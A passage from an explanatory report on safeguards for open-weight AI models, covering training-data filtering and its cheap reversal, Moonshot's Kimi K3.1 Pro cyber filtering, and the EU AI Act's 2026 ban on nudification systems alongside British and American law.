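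Undoing the filter was cheap at every model size. With the removed sequences available, retraining the largest model to match its unfiltered counterpart at modelling viral sequences cost $47 to $79. A filter can therefore have a larger effect on larger models and still be easy to reverse. The cost rose with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues found that the share of the original training needed to reverse the filter rose too. Rathi and Radford had not seen that share rise, so neither result is a safe basis for predicting the cost for a leading language model.

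### Developers that filter

Developers of biological models have adopted filtering more readily than any other safeguard, according to Maiwald and colleagues. The developers of Evo 2, a genome model, and ESM3-open, a protein model, left large sets of viral data out of training. Many developers of general language models also filter, but often for other purposes. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing sexual content and personal data, and leaves filters for specific harms to future work.

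The Chinese company Moonshot AI went further with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with about 3 trillion weights that it announced in October 2026. It removed security-related material from two later stages of training while keeping general programming tasks, as Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. It then measured how often the model could exploit real software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports these results from the company's test:

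| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro with the security material removed | 81.0% |
| The same model without the removal | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

The removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. A model that solves 81% of such tasks clearly has the ability, so Moonshot could not make an inability argument. The result is also a poor test of *Deep Ignorance*, because K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3 and the company did not filter K3's original training text. Later training could still build on any security knowledge K3 had learned from that text.

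Moonshot's stated aim was more modest. The company said it did not want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (quoted in Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*). This is an argument about marginal risk, like the second step of OpenAI's case for gpt-oss, and DeepSeek's higher score gives it some support. But Moonshot also compared the model with closed models that had been public for at least three months, whose developers can still filter requests and ban users. A downloadable model can therefore add considerable risk even if a hosted model is better at hacking.

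## The European Union's ban on nudification systems

Moonshot decided for itself how much hacking ability a downloadable model should have, but for NCII the European Union now has a legal requirement. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has banned systems that make such images since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. A general-purpose image generator is exempt if it has adequate safeguards. The Act does not settle whether a filter is adequate when anyone who downloads the generator can delete it.

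### Grok and the origin of the ban

In late December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI added an image-editing feature to Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. Within days, users were making realistic sexual images of real women and girls, according to Briefly's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes*. In *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, an article for the German news site netzpolitik.org, Köver (2026) notes that apps for undressing people had been spreading for years and had become simple enough for children to use. But Grok attracted more public attention than any of them.

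Grok's users could undress real people in pictures without having to remove a filter. The model ran on servers that the company controlled, so the company could have checked every prompt and picture. X blocked Grok from undressing real people after an international outcry, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). A company that hosts a model can enforce a filter but may have no particular reason to, and the threat of a fine can give it one. A fine can also influence what the developer of a downloadable model publishes, but it does not keep the filter in place on users' computers.

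The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act did not include a ban on nudification systems. The Council, which represents national governments, added one to its negotiating position in March 2026, and the European Parliament added an equivalent, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Both institutions signed the final text on 8 July. In *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objects that lawmakers rushed the ban and bypassed the Act's procedure for reviewing its list of prohibited practices.

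### What the ban covers

The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adds two prohibitions to Article 5 of the AI Act. One covers systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material, with an exception where national law provides a defence, such as for police work or for testing whether a system complies.

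"Realistic" describes the person, not the setting, so a believable nude of an actress on the moon would count as realistic, while a cartoon of her would not. The ban does not cover images of invented people or edits that make an existing intimate picture no more explicit, such as brightening it.

The Act distinguishes providers from deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and supplies it under its own name, even free of charge. A deployer uses a system for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. Deployers break the new rules only if they use a system in order to make the prohibited material, so a deployer who generates a nude by accident does not break them.

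For providers, the wording reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes two situations in which supplying a system is illegal:

- Making the prohibited material is the system's intended purpose.
- The material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that does not require significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The safeguards must reliably prevent the material and correct any misuse that people observe or report.

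Dedicated nudification apps fall under the first. The second could apply to a general image generator, whose developer has two possible defences. An inability argument claims that nobody can get such images from the system without modifying it significantly. A control argument claims that the safeguards reliably stop people from getting them.

Under the regulation, systems meant to make intimate images of real people who have agreed to it should include a way to collect and prove their consent. Civitai had no way to do this.

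### Fines and enforcement

A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. The 7% limit is the higher of the two for companies with a turnover above €500 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the Act uses the lower limit, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million would pay at most €140,000.

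Köver reports that national authorities enforce the ban and the Commission's AI Office coordinates them, though the official text on EUR-Lex gives the AI Office a larger role. Germany's authority, the Federal Network Agency, has more than 40 new posts for its tasks. Under the official text, with some exceptions, the AI Office alone supervises providers who build a system on their own general-purpose model. It also supervises providers of AI systems within very large online platforms. Grok on X fits both descriptions. A national authority would normally supervise a small company that builds an app on somebody else's open-weight model. In the cases it supervises, the AI Office can also impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day that a company fails to comply.

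Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* calls enforcement of Article 5 highly fragmented. The Brussels Times reports that a week before the ban began, 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for it. On 3 December, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short a time to judge the ban, but many such sites operate from outside the EU and may be hard to fine.

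### Whether a filter that users can delete is adequate

Recital 12 of the regulation explains what "adequate" means. (Recitals are explanatory paragraphs before the articles that guide courts but do not bind them.) The version in the Official Journal of the European Union lists cleaning the training data, refusal training, filters on prompts and outputs, usage restrictions and abuse detection as possible safeguards. A filter is adequate if it matches the state of the art and "demonstrably" prevents the material or makes it sufficiently unlikely. The provider must account for foreseeable ways around the filter that involve no significant technical modification.

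Read strictly, this disqualifies a filter that comes with a downloadable generator if nothing else prevents the material. Stability AI told users of Stable Diffusion 1 that they could readily adjust the filter's settings. Switching the filter off leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it is hard to call that a significant modification. Removal is also foreseeable, much as machinery standards treat the defeat of a guard as foreseeable misuse. The developer would then have to build a safeguard into the weights or leave the ability to generate the material out of the model.

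A developer could answer that the regulation requires only what is reasonable for the system. Under Recital 12, the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate images. If every known safeguard for an open-weight image generator is easy to remove, a developer who uses the best of them has matched the state of the art. On this view, demanding more would effectively ban the open release of any capable image generator, and lawmakers would surely have said so if they had intended that.

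The strict reading fits the wording better, because a safeguard must demonstrably work as well as match the state of the art. Recital 12's allowance for open-source releases appears in a sentence about correcting misuse after somebody has got around a safeguard. It helps a developer who cannot recall old copies, but it does not clearly lower the standard for preventing misuse at release.

The phrase about making the material sufficiently unlikely gives more support to the lenient reading. In the illustrative calculation for the image generator, a fifth of harmful requests went to copies without filters, and the filters stopped about 80% of all harmful requests. A developer might call that a sufficient reduction. A regulator could reply that the developer cannot measure what share of harmful requests goes to unfiltered copies after a real release, and so cannot demonstrate such a reduction.

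"Significant" modification could refer to the work a user has to do or to how much the system changes, and the two readings give different answers.

| What a user does to a downloaded generator | Significant, judged by the user's work? | Significant, judged by the change to the system? |
|---|---|---|
| Switches off the filter | No | Arguable, since the weights stay the same but a safety component is gone |
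| Loads an adapter that someone else made | No | Probably |
| Trains an adapter | Perhaps, since it takes little time but some skill | Probably |
| Retrains the model on a large dataset | Yes | Yes |

Ready-made adapters are the hardest case. Suppose a developer removes sexual images from the training data, as Stability AI did for Stable Diffusion 2, and a stranger publishes an adapter that restores the ability. If whether a modification is significant depends on the user's work, thousands of people can get prohibited images without a significant modification, and the developer may lose the first defence because of the stranger's adapter. If it depends on the change to the system, the developer keeps that defence however many people use the adapter.

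The Commission could choose between these interpretations in its guidelines on the ban, but the EU's Court of Justice would make the final decision. The Commission has published a draft of the guidelines, which is open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

Image-editing tools are a less doubtful case, because most of the models tested in the Hugging Face audit undressed a person in an image on a plain request, without any modification. A supplier of such a tool without a filter has neither defence.

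### Who is responsible after a modification

Köver writes that under the new rules, someone who deliberately changes an open model, for example by removing its safeguards, legally creates a new system and is liable for it. Neither the new parts of Article 5 nor Recital 12 contains such a rule, though it would be a sensible division of responsibility.

The closest match is Article 25 of the AI Act. Under this article, somebody who turns an existing system into a "high-risk" one, such as a tool for selecting job applicants, replaces the original provider as the provider of that particular system. But Article 25 does not directly apply to a nudification system, because high-risk systems are legal if they meet certain requirements and are a separate category from the practices that Article 5 prohibits.

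Under the Act's ordinary definitions, a company that strips the safeguards from an open model and sells access to the result under its own name is a provider of that system. If the company advertises the system for undressing people, its intended purpose is clear and no safeguard would make it legal. It is less clear how the Act applies to a hobbyist who uploads a stripped model for free, because the Act's definition of supply on the market covers free products only when they are supplied as part of a commercial activity.

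The definitions also do not exempt the original developer. A regulator can still examine whether the first release had adequate safeguards, given that people were likely to remove them. The developer and the modifier could both be liable, each for their own version.

A different rule applies to the Act's duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, such as documenting the model and having a copyright policy. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies such a model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the modification takes more than about a third of the computing used to train the original. For Stable Diffusion 1, that would be about 50,000 hours of processor time, while efficient fine-tuning typically takes less than one hour. No adapter comes close to the threshold, and neither do the methods that remove a language model's refusals with little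 computing.

The one-third rule is reasonable for documentation duties, since a person who fine-tunes a model for an afternoon cannot document how somebody else trained it. It is a poor measure of how dangerous a change is, because a change that uses almost no computing can remove every refusal. Article 5 has no computing threshold, so a person whose changes use far less than one third of the original computing can still supply a prohibited system.

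### The law applied to four people in the chain

A base-model developer cannot avoid the ban by using an open-source licence, because the AI Act exempts free and open-source systems from many of its rules but not from Article 5. The developer has a better argument that the ban does not apply if it publishes only weights. Article 5 prohibits systems, and the Act treats a model as a component that becomes a system only when somebody adds other parts, such as a user interface. A developer who publishes a ready-to-run pipeline with a filter therefore looks more like a provider than one who publishes only the weights, with no protection. Lawmakers almost certainly did not want to favour the developer without a filter, and the Commission's guidelines could close this gap.

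The ban is also difficult to apply to older releases. Köver reports that companies had until 2 December to adapt their systems. xAI could do that on its own servers, but Stability AI cannot change the copies of Stable Diffusion 1 that people saved in 2022. The Act also defines placing a system on the market as supplying it there for the first time, and Stable Diffusion 1 was first supplied four years before the ban.

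It is harder to say whether the maker of an adapter is a provider. A user who combines an adapter of a clothed actress with one for a sexual act has a system that makes NCII, but neither adapter's maker supplied that system. Civitai's rules had the same gap before May 2025. An uploader who merges both adapters into a base model and offers the result with an interface for making sexual images of the actress is much more clearly a provider.

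Hosting platforms are mostly outside the ban when they only store files. Article 5 prohibits placing a nudification system on the market, putting it into service and using it, and a site that stores another person's upload may be doing none of these. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, summarises the rule more broadly, as saying that such systems should not be made available on the EU market, which might seem to include a site that offers them for download. A platform still has duties under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, once it knows that it is hosting illegal content. A platform that runs its own image generator, as Civitai did, can also be a provider. Hugging Face's Spaces are in between, because an outsider writes the application and the company's computers run it.

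The ban probably does not cover someone who runs a model at home. Its prohibition on use applies to deployers, and the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional activity. A man who deletes the filter and makes sexual images of a colleague for himself would not break the AI Act unless he did it as part of a business. National criminal law may still apply. A 2024 EU directive on violence against women requires member states, by June 2027, to make it a crime to produce such images and then make them public where this is likely to cause serious harm. Each country decides whether to punish someone who makes the images but keeps them private.

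The ban therefore hardly reaches users, who alone control the filters on a downloaded copy. It can still influence the supply of generators, because a company that wants to sell in Europe has a strong reason to test its generator without the filter before publishing it.

### How much to expect of open developers

In April 2026, before lawmakers had agreed the final text, AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit that studies automated decisions, warned in *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* that the ban could go too far with open-source AI. It argued that providers should not be liable for misuse by others if they had taken appropriate precautions and their systems did not explicitly facilitate sexual deepfakes. According to Køver, the concern is that developers who had to answer for every conceivable misuse might stop publishing models, which would hamper independent research and leave the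 market to the few large companies that already dominate it.

Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, argue for a wider ban that also covers the misuse of open-weight models. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found that the sites depicted 50 of them in deepfake pornography or associated them with it. Of these, 46 were women, about one in six of the women in the Parliament. These counts include pages that use a politician's name to attract searches. Only eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated images that were still online. Twenty-two members had a page on a "gateway" site, which shows a person's biography or portrait next to a link to a nudification app.

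Shultz and colleagues object that European rules mostly take effect after the harm is done, depend on victims to find and report the images, and put the strongest duties on the largest platforms, although most of the harm occurs on small sites. They would extend duties to app stores, payment companies, web hosts and domain registrars. For open-weight models, there is a further reason to place duties on the developer, because only the developer can change a model before anyone else has a copy.

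The two positions are closer than they seem, because AlgorithmWatch would protect only developers who take appropriate precautions, and the final text requires only reasonable ones. It is unclear under either standard whether a removable filter is enough. A developer who filters the training data, tests the model after fine-tuning and publishes the results would have a good case under both, while one who adds a filter and tells users how to switch it off would have a weak case under the regulation. Requiring more of the second developer would probably not harm open research.

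### British and American law

British law covers both images and tools. In England and Wales, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. The offence has no exception for private use, so it can apply to a person acting at home, whom the AI Act leaves out. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced by the government in February 2025, included an offence of making, possessing or supplying an AI tool made or adapted to produce child sexual abuse images, with up to five years in prison. In December 2025 the government said it would ban nudification tools as well. An offence that depends on what a tool was made or adapted for is easier to apply to a specialised adapter than to a general image generator, whose developer can point to its many other uses. According to Shultz and colleagues, Britain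 has also enacted a rule requiring platforms to remove AI-generated NCII within 48 hours.

The American Take It Down Act, in force since May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish, or threaten to publish, intimate images of a person without their consent, including realistic AI fakes. Since May 2026 platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against those that do not. ComplexDiscovery's *Three jurisdictions, two weeks* points out that the EU's ban applies a step earlier, to the systems that make the images. The American law has no equivalent of Article 5 for someone who publishes a generator or removes its filter, and it does not cover a user who makes images without sharing them or threatening to. But because it does not depend on any safeguard in the model, a victim can demand removal whether the picture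 came from Grok, a commercial app or a copy of Stable Diffusion with the filter deleted.
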